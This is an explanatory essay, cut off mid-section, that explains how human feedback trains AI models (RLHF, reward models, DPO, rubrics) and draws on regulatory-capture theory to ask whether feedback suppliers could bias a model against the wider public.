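# Capture of AI values by the people who supply the feedback

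## How human feedback shapes an AI model

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge their models' answers, then adjust the models to produce more answers like the ones those people approved of. OpenAI does this for medicine with doctors. According to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), by June more than 260 physicians across 60 countries had reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers. The physicians point out where an answer misses context, sounds too confident or should push the person harder to seek care, and OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics, written lists of criteria for grading an answer. OpenAI (2026) said in January, when it announced a version of ChatGPT for hospitals, that the physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training".

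The model then answers people who had no part in grading it. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, or roughly a million for every physician on the panel. On most points the doctors and these users surely want the same thing: correct facts, plain words and a warning when a symptom is dangerous. There is more room for disagreement about how urgently the model should encourage people to follow up with a clinician. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* says physicians helped to shape this, but a doctor, an uninsured patient and a health service with a long waiting list could all honestly give different answers.

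The physicians are feedback suppliers, meaning anyone whose judgments help to train a model, including annotators (people paid to compare, rate or correct its answers), hired experts, ordinary users and business clients. The affected public is everyone the finished model affects, including people who never use it. The question is whether a model tuned on its suppliers' judgments comes to favour the suppliers to the public's detriment, as a regulator can come to favour the industry it oversees. Answering this requires knowing how a person's judgment gets into a model.

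### From predicting text to answering questions

Training a language model starts with pre-training, in which a computer processes an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model that went through further training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

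In pre-training, a model learns from whatever people have written, good and bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A useful model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to present it as true in half of its answers on the subject. Some process has to select among the model's possible responses, and much of that selection is based on human judgments.

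*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for its GPT-3 model to imitate. This stage used about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types in). The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to another set of 33,000 prompts. They saw between four and nine answers per prompt, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. They also gave answers overall marks from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, but the next stage of training used the rankings. Comparisons are practical to collect because it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

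### The reward model

Nobody can rank every answer that a model might ever write. OpenAI therefore trained a second model to predict the contractors' choices. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, a score. A statistical formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that the annotator picks A. Only the difference affects the prediction, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same result as scores of 103 and 102. The scale therefore has no natural zero. OpenAI set one by shifting the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

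To train the reward model, the computer gives each comparison a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator preferred A and 1.31 when the annotator preferred B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle into the pattern that best reproduces the annotators' choices. The usual method fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons as if a single person had made them all. This practice, called pooling, has a greater effect when the annotators disagree more.

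### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The developer then uses the reward model to train the main model by trial and error. The main model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This step is reinforcement learning, and the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human grades. From this stage on, the contractors' opinions reach the model only through the reward model's scores, so they also affect answers that no contractor ever saw.

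A second force holds the model back. Left to chase the score alone, a model drifts into odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate, because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point. The quantity to maximise is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback-Leibler, or KL, divergence) and β is a number that the developer chooses. The starting model is the pre-trained model after it has learned to imitate the written answers. OpenAI added a further tether in some versions of InstructGPT by mixing in more ordinary pre-training text, since RLHF on its own had made the model worse at certain standard language tests.

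Rafailov and colleagues derive the exact effect of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the odds of the model giving answer A over answer B equal the odds under the starting model, multiplied by exp(difference in scores / β). A one-point lead multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The developer's choice of β therefore determines how far the suppliers' preferences can override the model's habits from pre-training. An answer that the starting model would almost never write needs a very large lead to appear at all.

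### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is laborious because it involves several models, and the main one has to keep generating fresh answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), by reversing the last mathematical step. Since the scores and β determine the ideal model, the scores can be worked out from the ideal model. The score of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the tuned model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term takes a lot of computation to work out, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

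The developer can apply the remaining penalty directly to the main model, without a separate reward model or a trial-and-error stage. For each comparison, training raises the probability of the answer the annotator preferred and lowers that of the other, making the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as the older method at summarizing, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text. Lambert recounts that DPO became popular some months after its publication, once developers had found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in each adjustment).

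DPO changes little about the risk of capture. It uses the same comparisons as methods that train a separate reward model, and makes the same assumption about how preferences produce choices. The people who supplied the comparisons therefore have just as much influence as before. Outsiders have one fewer component to inspect, because there is no separate reward model.

Developers now combine comparisons of either sort with other training methods. Lambert describes today's post-training (everything after pre-training) as many rounds that mix imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths problems with known answers. An annotator's taste hardly affects training on those tasks. Tone, tact and how much caution to show can't be checked this way, so developers still need someone's judgment on them.

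### Rubrics and written principles

One way to get that judgment is with a rubric, as OpenAI does with its physicians. The developer asks people what criteria a good answer should meet, rather than which answer they prefer. A judge, usually another AI model, then checks an answer against each criterion, and the verdicts combine into a single reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used 7 to 20 criteria per prompt in medicine and science, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. AI models wrote these rubrics from reference answers because rubrics by human experts were scarce.

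*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the common way to combine the verdicts is to add up the points for the criteria an answer meets. Suppose a medical rubric gives five points for naming a danger sign, three for plain language and two for asking about other medicines. An answer that only names the danger sign earns five points, and so does one that misses it but meets the other two criteria. Whoever sets the points has decided that these answers are equally good. The paper proposes replacing the fixed points with a method from educational testing, which estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from poor ones. In the paper's tests with a small model, this method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method. It also means that a trained network sets the weights instead of the rubric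 writer.

In its announcements, OpenAI presents the physicians' rubrics mainly as a way to evaluate models. It says that physicians' feedback informs training but does not describe how, so it is unclear how directly the rubrics influence the models' health answers.

Developers can also reduce human input to a short list of principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to train an assistant to be harmless. They started with an assistant that RLHF had already made helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The assistant criticized its own answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, sometimes several times, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons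 in training the reward model, and the rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

AI feedback of this kind still depends on people. Bai and colleagues kept human comparisons for helpfulness and replaced them only for harmlessness. People also have to write the principles. The researchers wrote about ten, in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and recommended that a larger set of stakeholders redo the work for real use. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a much longer public statement of how that company's models should behave, has a similar role. OpenAI trains its models to follow it and acknowledges that they do not yet do so fully. Written principles shift influence from a crowd of annotators to a few writers, but outsiders can read the principles, unlike tens of thousands of private comparisons.

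### Four decisions

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sets out four decisions that a developer has to make, whatever the technique: whom to ask for feedback, what instructions to give, how to check the answers and how to combine them. Developers have made these decisions in quite different ways.

Developers first choose who will give feedback. OpenAI recruited its InstructGPT contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and gave them a screening test. Among other things, the test measured how often they agreed with OpenAI's own researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF in the same year, but picked crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement. Developers can also get feedback without recruiting people. Stanford CRFM's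 *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's statement that training data for two of its later models included material from users as well as from human trainers and researchers.

The same person can judge an answer differently under different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they graded answers for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they graded the finished model. The researchers also wrote detailed guidance and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. At Anthropic, the crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne concludes that OpenAI used its contractors to apply the researchers' own judgment to more cases than the researchers had time for, while Anthropic treated its workers as an independent source of evidence.

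Developers usually check annotators' work by measuring how often they agree with the developer's sample answers or with one another. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Coyne points out that such a figure measures quality only if the question has a right answer. When annotators disagree because they want different things, low agreement reflects that difference rather than careless work. A developer can also have new people judge the model's answers. For its 2026 health model, OpenAI had physicians write their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with the model's. The panel came from the same profession that had helped define a good answer, and it rated the model's answers higher.

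The last decision is how to combine the annotators' judgments. If 60 out of 100 annotators call an answer offensive, the developer can record either "offensive" or 0.6. Recording "offensive" treats the other 40 judgments as noise, which is reasonable if those annotators simply made a mistake. Recording 0.6 keeps the share who disagreed in the data.

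## What economists and political scientists mean by capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency meant to protect the public from an industry serves the industry instead. The idea is older than the theories about it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and he expected it to adopt the railways' view more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that scholars have long quoted this letter as evidence of capture, although it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

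Olney's letter also does not explain why a regulator would change sides. Economists and political scientists have since offered several explanations, which differ on how much the industry has to do to cause the change.

### Why small groups organize and large ones do not

Theories of capture build on *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson examined when people with a shared interest will act on it. If a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. The problem gets worse as the group grows, because each person's share of the gain shrinks and the group becomes harder to organise.

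Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million people to ten firms. Each person loses $1 and each firm gains $10 million, so the two sides have the same total amount at stake. If a lobbying campaign to keep the rule costs $2 million a year, any one of the firms could pay for all of it and still come out $8 million ahead.

The public could match that campaign if each person gave two cents, but contacting people and collecting their money would cost more than that. At a dollar per person, the public would spend its entire $100 million before hiring a lobbyist, while the ten firms would spend $10 to organize. Most people would never hear of the rule, because an hour spent reading about it is worth more to them than the dollar they might save.

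Olson assumed that people weigh their own costs and benefits, and that nobody can exclude non-contributors from the gain. Large groups sometimes get round the problem by offering benefits only to members, as trade unions and motoring clubs do. They can also have an advantage that Olson's analysis leaves out. Gunnar Trumbull, a political scientist, argued in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that retirees, patients and consumers have often won representation, partly because policymakers see a broad group as more legitimate than a narrow one asking for favours.

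### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler used this logic to explain where regulation comes from. He argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. Most economists at the time thought that governments regulated industries to protect the public, and that harmful rules were mistakes or side effects of pursuing some other social goal. Stigler's article is now the standard reference for capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

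Stigler described a kind of market in which industries seek the use of a power that the government has and no company does, the power to compel people. An industry can ask for subsidies, barriers that keep out new competitors, measures against rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or officially fixed prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler reckoned the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

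Politicians supply the regulation, and in return the industry gives them votes and resources, such as campaign contributions or jobs for party workers. Voters rarely stop the deal, because every few years they choose a single representative who decides on many policies. Someone who dislikes the oil quotas can't vote against them separately, and has little reason to study them. But a politician who turns down ten industries can expect all ten to work for an opponent.

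Some of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that every American state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. Railways were losing business to trucks and wanted the limits low. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the 48 states, Stigler found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances (and so had less to fear from trucks) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A government that only wanted to protect its highways would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, but that motive would not explain why the length of rail journeys made a difference.

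Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. Licensing keeps competitors out by making it a crime to practise without a licence, so occupations with more political power should get licensing laws earlier. Stigler took 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians, and compared the year in which each state first licensed them with two measures of power: the occupation's share of the state's workforce, and the proportion of its members living in large cities, where they could organize more easily. Nine of the 22 resulting relationships were statistically significant, all in the direction Stigler expected. Some of the other 13 ran in the opposite direction. The two measures explained less than 1% of the variation between states for embalmers, and a third for veterinarians, the best case. Stigler called the results "not robust" and attributed this to crude data.

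Comparisons between occupations fitted Stigler's theory somewhat better. In the 1960 census figures, ten licensed professions had average earnings of $8,741, against $5,768 for seven unlicensed ones, and their members were much less likely to work for an employer who might resist licensing. But high earnings could result from licensing as well as help a profession obtain it. Stigler assumed that the licensed professions had also earned more before licensing, but he gave no figures.

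### Peltzman and Wilson on partial capture

Even in Stigler's examples, the industry did not get everything it wanted. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. This division made little commercial sense but reflected the number of small refiners with a vote. Sam Peltzman developed a general theory of such compromises in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976).

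Peltzman's politician sets the price an industry may charge, and wants as much political support as possible. Support rises with the industry's profit and falls as consumers pay more. The best price for the politician is the one at which a further small increase would gain exactly as much support from the industry as it lost among consumers:

M<sub>π</sub> × π′(p) = −M<sub>p</sub>

Here p is the price and π′(p) is the extra profit from raising it slightly. M<sub>π</sub> is the support gained for each extra dollar of profit, and −M<sub>p</sub> is the support lost directly because of the higher price.

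This condition rules out the price a monopolist would choose. Profit peaks at that price, so π′(p) is zero and a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing, while consumers welcome it. The politician therefore always sets a price that leaves the industry with less than its maximum profit.

An invented example shows how far a politician's chosen price can fall below the monopoly price. Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and buyers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar of the price. A monopolist would charge $60. A politician who gave equal weight to a dollar for consumers and a dollar of profit would set the price at $20. If the politician gave profit one and a half times the weight, the price would be $40, and at three times the weight it would be $52. The industry would still make three-quarters of the monopoly profit at $40 and 96% at $52.

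Peltzman's later view was also less absolute than Stigler's. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts his point that rules which improve health or safety overall can still protect established firms. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires trials that large drug companies can afford far more easily than small ones can. That advantage doesn't show that the large companies brought about the requirement, or that patients would be better off without it.

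The political scientist James Q. Wilson approached the question by asking who pays for a policy and who gains from it. Wilson's scheme, set out in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), has four cases:

| | A small group pays | The cost is spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **A small group gains** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight | Client politics: the beneficiaries meet little resistance |
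| **The gain is spread widely** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public | Majoritarian politics: broad opinion decides |

The rule that costs everyone a dollar is an example of client politics, where Wilson would expect capture. Olson's argument mainly describes that case. It does not easily explain laws that impose heavy costs on a few companies for the benefit of everyone, such as the car safety rules that Ralph Nader campaigned for in the 1960s. Wilson attributes such laws to a skilled advocate who turns a widespread but weak interest into a public cause, often with the help of a scandal.

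### What the agency knows

In the accounts so far, politicians and industries do the bargaining and the regulator hardly appears. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988 working paper; journal article 1991) focuses on the regulatory agency. It models a company, an agency that watches it, and a Congress that wants to serve the public but depends on the agency for information.

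The company's technology is either efficient or inefficient. Congress can see the company's costs but can't tell whether low costs reflect good technology or hard work by the managers. An efficient company can therefore pretend to be inefficient and meet the cost target for an inefficient one with less effort. To prevent this, Congress has to let an efficient company keep some extra money, which economists call an information rent.

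The agency sometimes discovers which technology the company has. When it does, it can prove this to Congress or say it found nothing, but it cannot invent a false finding. An efficient company would lose its rent if the agency told the truth, so it is willing to reward the agency for staying silent. Outright bribes are uncommon. Laffont and Tirole list subtler inducements, including the prospect of a job in the industry, friendly personal relations and the industry's refraining from public criticism of the agency.

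Such favours are an inefficient way to pay someone. If giving officials a benefit worth $1 costs the company $(1 + λ), Congress can keep the agency honest by meeting this condition:

(1 + λ) × (official reward for revealing the truth) ≥ company's rent

Suppose the rent is $10 million and λ is 1, so the company must spend $2 for every $1 that reaches the officials. The most it can offer is worth $5 million to them, and Congress has to pay them at least that much to report truthfully. Congress can also reduce the rent by paying companies closer to their actual costs. Companies then gain less by concealing information, but an inefficient company also has less reason to cut its costs, and prices rise. The threat of capture therefore costs the public money even if no official takes a favour.

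The model also has an unexpected result about which groups have power. Because the agency can only hide information, influence over it is useless to groups that want Congress to know the truth, such as consumers who want more output at lower prices. Influence is useful to local residents who want a polluting factory to produce less, since a poorly informed Congress orders less output from an inefficient company. The residents and the company then both gain from the agency's silence, though for different reasons. If the residents instead want the factory to install cleaner equipment, they need Congress to know what the equipment really costs, and they lose their influence over the agency.

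Laffont and Tirole admit that a public-spirited Congress is an oversimplification. In their theory, capture also requires both that the agency know something Congress does not and that someone reward the agency for keeping quiet, so an honest agency would not be captured.

### Capture by information

In the model above, the problem starts when an agency hides what it knows. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued that even an honest agency can be captured. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes agencies that receive more material than they can handle, most of it from one side.

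Wagner traced the problem to reforms meant to prevent capture. From the 1970s, Congress and the courts opened up American rule-making, which critics associated with private deals. Agencies now have to consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and people who object can challenge the result in court. But the law sets almost no limit on how much anyone may submit and doesn't require them to identify what is relevant. A company with a lot at stake has good reason to submit every study and argument, in case it needs one later.

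As the file grows, it takes more lawyers and scientists to follow it. Groups that speak for the general public find it hard to keep up, especially when the issues are too technical to interest donors or the press, and some drop out. The agency then has fewer people to tell it which of the remaining claims are wrong or irrelevant. Its staff have to keep answering letters, calls and petitions, which leaves them less time to form their own view. The rule then shifts towards the concerns of whoever is still taking part.

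Wagner's main examples were pollution and toxic chemicals, because the rules on them are so technical. Officials can be captured this way even if they are determined to resist the industry, and even if the companies are only trying to make their cases complete. Wagner allowed that companies may also flood officials with information deliberately, and noted that an agency can itself bury its critics in detail. In all these cases the side with more money and expertise has the advantage, so Olson's logic still helps to explain who is missing, even when nobody offers the officials a reward.

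### Capture by contact

Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook by spending time with its people. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) called this cultural capture and used it to explain why American bank regulators were so accommodating before the crash of 2007–2009.

One of Kwak's examples began in 1992, when Barbara Smiley of California sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that late fees counted as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where the bank had put its credit card business because the rules there suited it. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. In 2003, the same agency proposed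 to shield banks from more state laws and received over 2,700 letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency adopted the core of it.

Kwak was careful not to call this plain capture, though it looks like it. Sparing banks from 50 different sets of rules could have made credit cheaper, and many sensible people thought it would. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad at the time. Kwak wanted to know why the regulators so often found the banks' case more convincing when both sides had a plausible one.

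Kwak suggested that part of the answer is that people do not form opinions on evidence alone. ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, summarizes the argument as follows. Regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, they tend to defer to people of high status, and social ties can have a similar effect. A regulator who has the same kind of education as the bankers, and meets them far more often than the people who pay late fees, may sincerely conclude that what is good for banks is good for everyone. Cultural influence does not require any payment, though it can work alongside the usual inducements.

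The theory is plausible but very hard to test, as Kwak fully conceded in a later article, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Any regulatory decision has several possible causes, and nobody collects data on social ties such as whose children go to school together. It is also hard to tell a regulator who has absorbed the industry's outlook from one who has listened to its arguments and found them good.

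### A definition, and degrees of capture

With so many possible mechanisms, scholars often used the word "capture" without saying what would count as capture. Carpenter and Moss proposed a definition in three parts. Regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest", it must move towards the interests of the regulated industry, and this must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They mention industry because it is usually the one suspected, but accept that a trade union or a group of activists could capture a regulator too.

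Anyone applying the definition has to say what the public interest is in the case at hand. Carpenter and Moss leave this to the person alleging capture, and ask that person to commit to an account that others could show to be wrong.

The requirement of intent is more controversial. Carpenter and Moss included it because an industry can benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a side effect of a policy that serves the public well. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but think this is less dangerous than the false alarms that are now common. They hold cultural capture to the same standard, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if companies set out to produce it for their own benefit. Wagner's companies that overload an agency by accident would not meet this standard, even though the public might lose as much as from a deliberate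 campaign. The requirement is therefore more useful for assigning blame than for judging whether an institution is working.

Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture from weak capture. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $100 million a year to the public without interference. If industry influence reduces that to $70 million, capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If the rule does $30 million more harm than good, capture is strong, and the public would gain from abolishing the rule or replacing it completely. The distinction depends on the effect on the public rather than on anyone's motives. An agency that cared only about the industry would still be only weakly captured if its rules did more good than harm.

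Capture can also mean less regulation. Stigler had in mind industries that wanted rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the most likely cases in recent decades involve what they call corrosive capture, in which companies get an agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. The banking decisions Kwak described are examples. Abolishing the regulator would do little to help in such cases, because it would give the companies more of what they wanted.

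### How common is it?

Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" has not held up well. Three years after his article, Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising explanation available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly concludes that private interests do distort regulation, and that regulation sometimes, but not always, does more harm than the problem it was meant to fix.

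Carpenter and Moss's book examines a range of mostly American agencies, from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, and finds that capture was far from complete in each. The editors think that weak capture may be widespread and strong capture much less so. Their selection of agencies can't show how common either is across government, but it does refute the idea that capture is inevitable and total.

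Airlines are probably the best case for Stigler's theory, though even they don't fit it fully. The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not allowed a single new major airline to start up by the time Stigler wrote. Carpenter and Moss consider this case the closest thing to a full demonstration of capture in the United States, though they say proof of the airlines' own role remains elusive. But Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 and later closed the board. If the airlines had controlled their regulation as firmly as Stigler supposed, they should have been able to prevent this.

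Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers look for capture. Stigler recommended inferring a law's purpose from its effects, by finding out who gained and concluding that the law was meant for them. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. W. Kip Viscusi, for instance, noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and inferred that the firms valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive because the public likes them, or because American laws are hard to change.

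In public debate, people often use "capture" for any regulatory decision they dislike. After the financial crisis, commentators on the left and the right both blamed capture, and Carpenter and Moss found that dozens of these claims had little solid evidence. The accusation is convenient because it lets people argue about policymakers' motives instead of whether the policy is right. It also tends to come with a demand to abolish the agency. A more careful definition may not change this much. In his review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Philip Wallach expected the book to have most influence on people who never read it, and saw it as an example of how social science becomes "rhetorical weaponry".

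### Pressure, information and contact

Olson, Stigler, Peltzman and Wilson all treat capture as the result of organized pressure. A group has to recognize its stake, gather money or votes, and offer them to someone with power, who responds to the offer. Laffont and Tirole's theory also requires an inducement, and adds the condition that the agency has information it can hide. Under any of these theories, a regulator would have no reason to favour the industry if no group organized or if officials could not be tempted.

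Wagner and Kwak explain how capture could happen anyway. Even a well-meaning official has to learn about a problem from someone, and will tend to go wrong if nearly all the documents or conversations come from one side. Engstrom (2013) distinguishes a structural problem, in which some interests can organize and others can't, from a "creeping colonization of ideas". The two often occur together, since an organized industry can afford more experts and meetings. But one-sided information can mislead an official even if the people who supply it want nothing in return and have never met one another. Most of the people whose judgments train an AI model have never organized to influence it, so if they capture it, the most likely reason is that the model learned much more from them than from everyone else.

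## What it would mean for feedback suppliers to capture a model

In the AI version of capture, the model takes the place of the regulatory agency, because it makes the many small decisions that affect people. The feedback suppliers take the place of the regulated industry. The developer is more like Congress, which sets up the agency and relies on others to tell it how the agency behaves.

The comparison fails in one important respect: an industry can offer an official help with a career or friendship, but a model has no career or friends. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system starts with no values of its own, only objectives that people give it. Suppliers can therefore capture a model only through what it learns from them.

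Feedback capture is a lasting bias in a model's behaviour towards its feedback suppliers, caused by their feedback, at the expense of the affected public. This definition excludes a fault that the developer fixes within days, because it does not last, and a bias that the model picked up in pre-training, because it has a different cause. It also excludes cases where hardly anyone is worse off, such as when the suppliers like shorter paragraphs than other people do.

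The term is not established, and the argument for it combines literatures that have had little contact. Researchers who ask whose feedback trains a model mostly treat this as a problem of aggregation, or how to turn conflicting judgments into one collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys that work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes the same approach when it warns that pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors produce "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) comes closer to a theory of capture because it addresses feedback from a "narrow, self-selected group", but it proposes a more representative panel as the remedy and does not explain who gains.

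*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) uses the phrase "regulatory capture" but deals with a different danger. The designers of a reinforcement learning system choose which signals it responds to. If the system comes to dominate a field that public agencies oversee, the agencies may reorganize the field to suit the system. None of these works applies Olson's or Stigler's reasoning to the people who supply feedback, so the argument below is an inference from separate literatures.

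### Five premises

A claim of feedback capture depends on five premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

| | Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The suppliers are a narrow part of the affected public. | Who supplies the feedback |
| **2** | Their preferences or interests differ from those of the rest. | This section |
| **3** | Training passes the difference on to the model. | How a share of the feedback becomes a share of the influence |
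| **4** | The difference survives other influences, such as pre-training and the developer's written rules. | Measuring whose views a model reflects |
| **5** | The suppliers gain at others' cost, without a justification that the others could accept. | Testing whether the suppliers caused the tilt and gain from it |

If the first four premises are true and the fifth is false, the model is biased towards its suppliers but they have not captured it. The fifth premise mentions justification because some groups ought to have extra influence. Pharmacists, for example, should have more say than others about which drugs are dangerous to combine, and a patient who knows nothing about pharmacy can see why.

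According to MINT's *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that RLHF, crowdsourcing and constitutional AI all fail to justify a model's answers where people reasonably disagree about right and wrong. If they are correct, almost any tilt on a moral question lacks a justification. Whether the tilt is capture then depends on whether the suppliers gain and others lose.

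### Where suppliers' interests conflict with other people's

The second premise is easiest to check by looking at particular relationships. Suppose a model that summarizes job applications is tuned on recruiters' ratings. A recruiter who recommends a bad hire will hear about it for months, but one who turns away a good applicant will probably never find out. Honest recruiters therefore have reason to prefer summaries that point out every gap in a career. Such summaries put an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent at a disadvantage.

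Lending is an example of this conflict. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 if a borrower repays a loan and loses $5,000 if the borrower defaults. The lender should make the loan only if the chance of repayment is at least 83%. Suppose also that the borrower ends up $2,000 better off after repaying and $1,000 worse off after defaulting. Counting both sides, the loan does more good than harm whenever the chance of repayment is above 67%. If loan officers grade a model's assessments by what is good for the lender, the model will learn to advise against loans with a repayment chance between 67% and 83%. This can happen even if the loan officers make no mistakes and care about their customers.

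Professionals and their clients have a milder conflict. A lawyer grading answers about a simple lease may well prefer one that recommends seeing a lawyer. This is good advice for some tenants, but others would pay for help they don't need. The lawyer knows more about what can go wrong, while tenants have a better idea of how the fee would affect their household.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a similar conflict. A platform offers users an AI shopping agent but instructs it to favour certain sellers, even when a lower price is available. The user gets a suitable item and may notice nothing wrong. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, this still counts as a harm because the agent owed the user its full loyalty. The bias here comes from the platform's instructions, but a similar one could arise if the agent were trained on ratings supplied by sellers.

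These examples all involve hired professionals or business clients. The second premise is weaker for ordinary annotators, who are more likely to be applicants and borrowers than employers and lenders. If their feedback biases a model on hiring or lending, it may well do so in the majority's favor. On many prompts, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, nobody's interests conflict. The second premise is therefore true of some suppliers on some subjects, and anyone alleging capture has to specify which suppliers and subjects they mean.

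### What annotators are supposed to do

A decision-maker can be captured only if it has a mandate, a purpose it is supposed to serve. An agency set up to promote an industry has not been captured when it promotes that industry. The mandate of a model's annotators is often unclear, and Coyne distinguishes three roles they might have.

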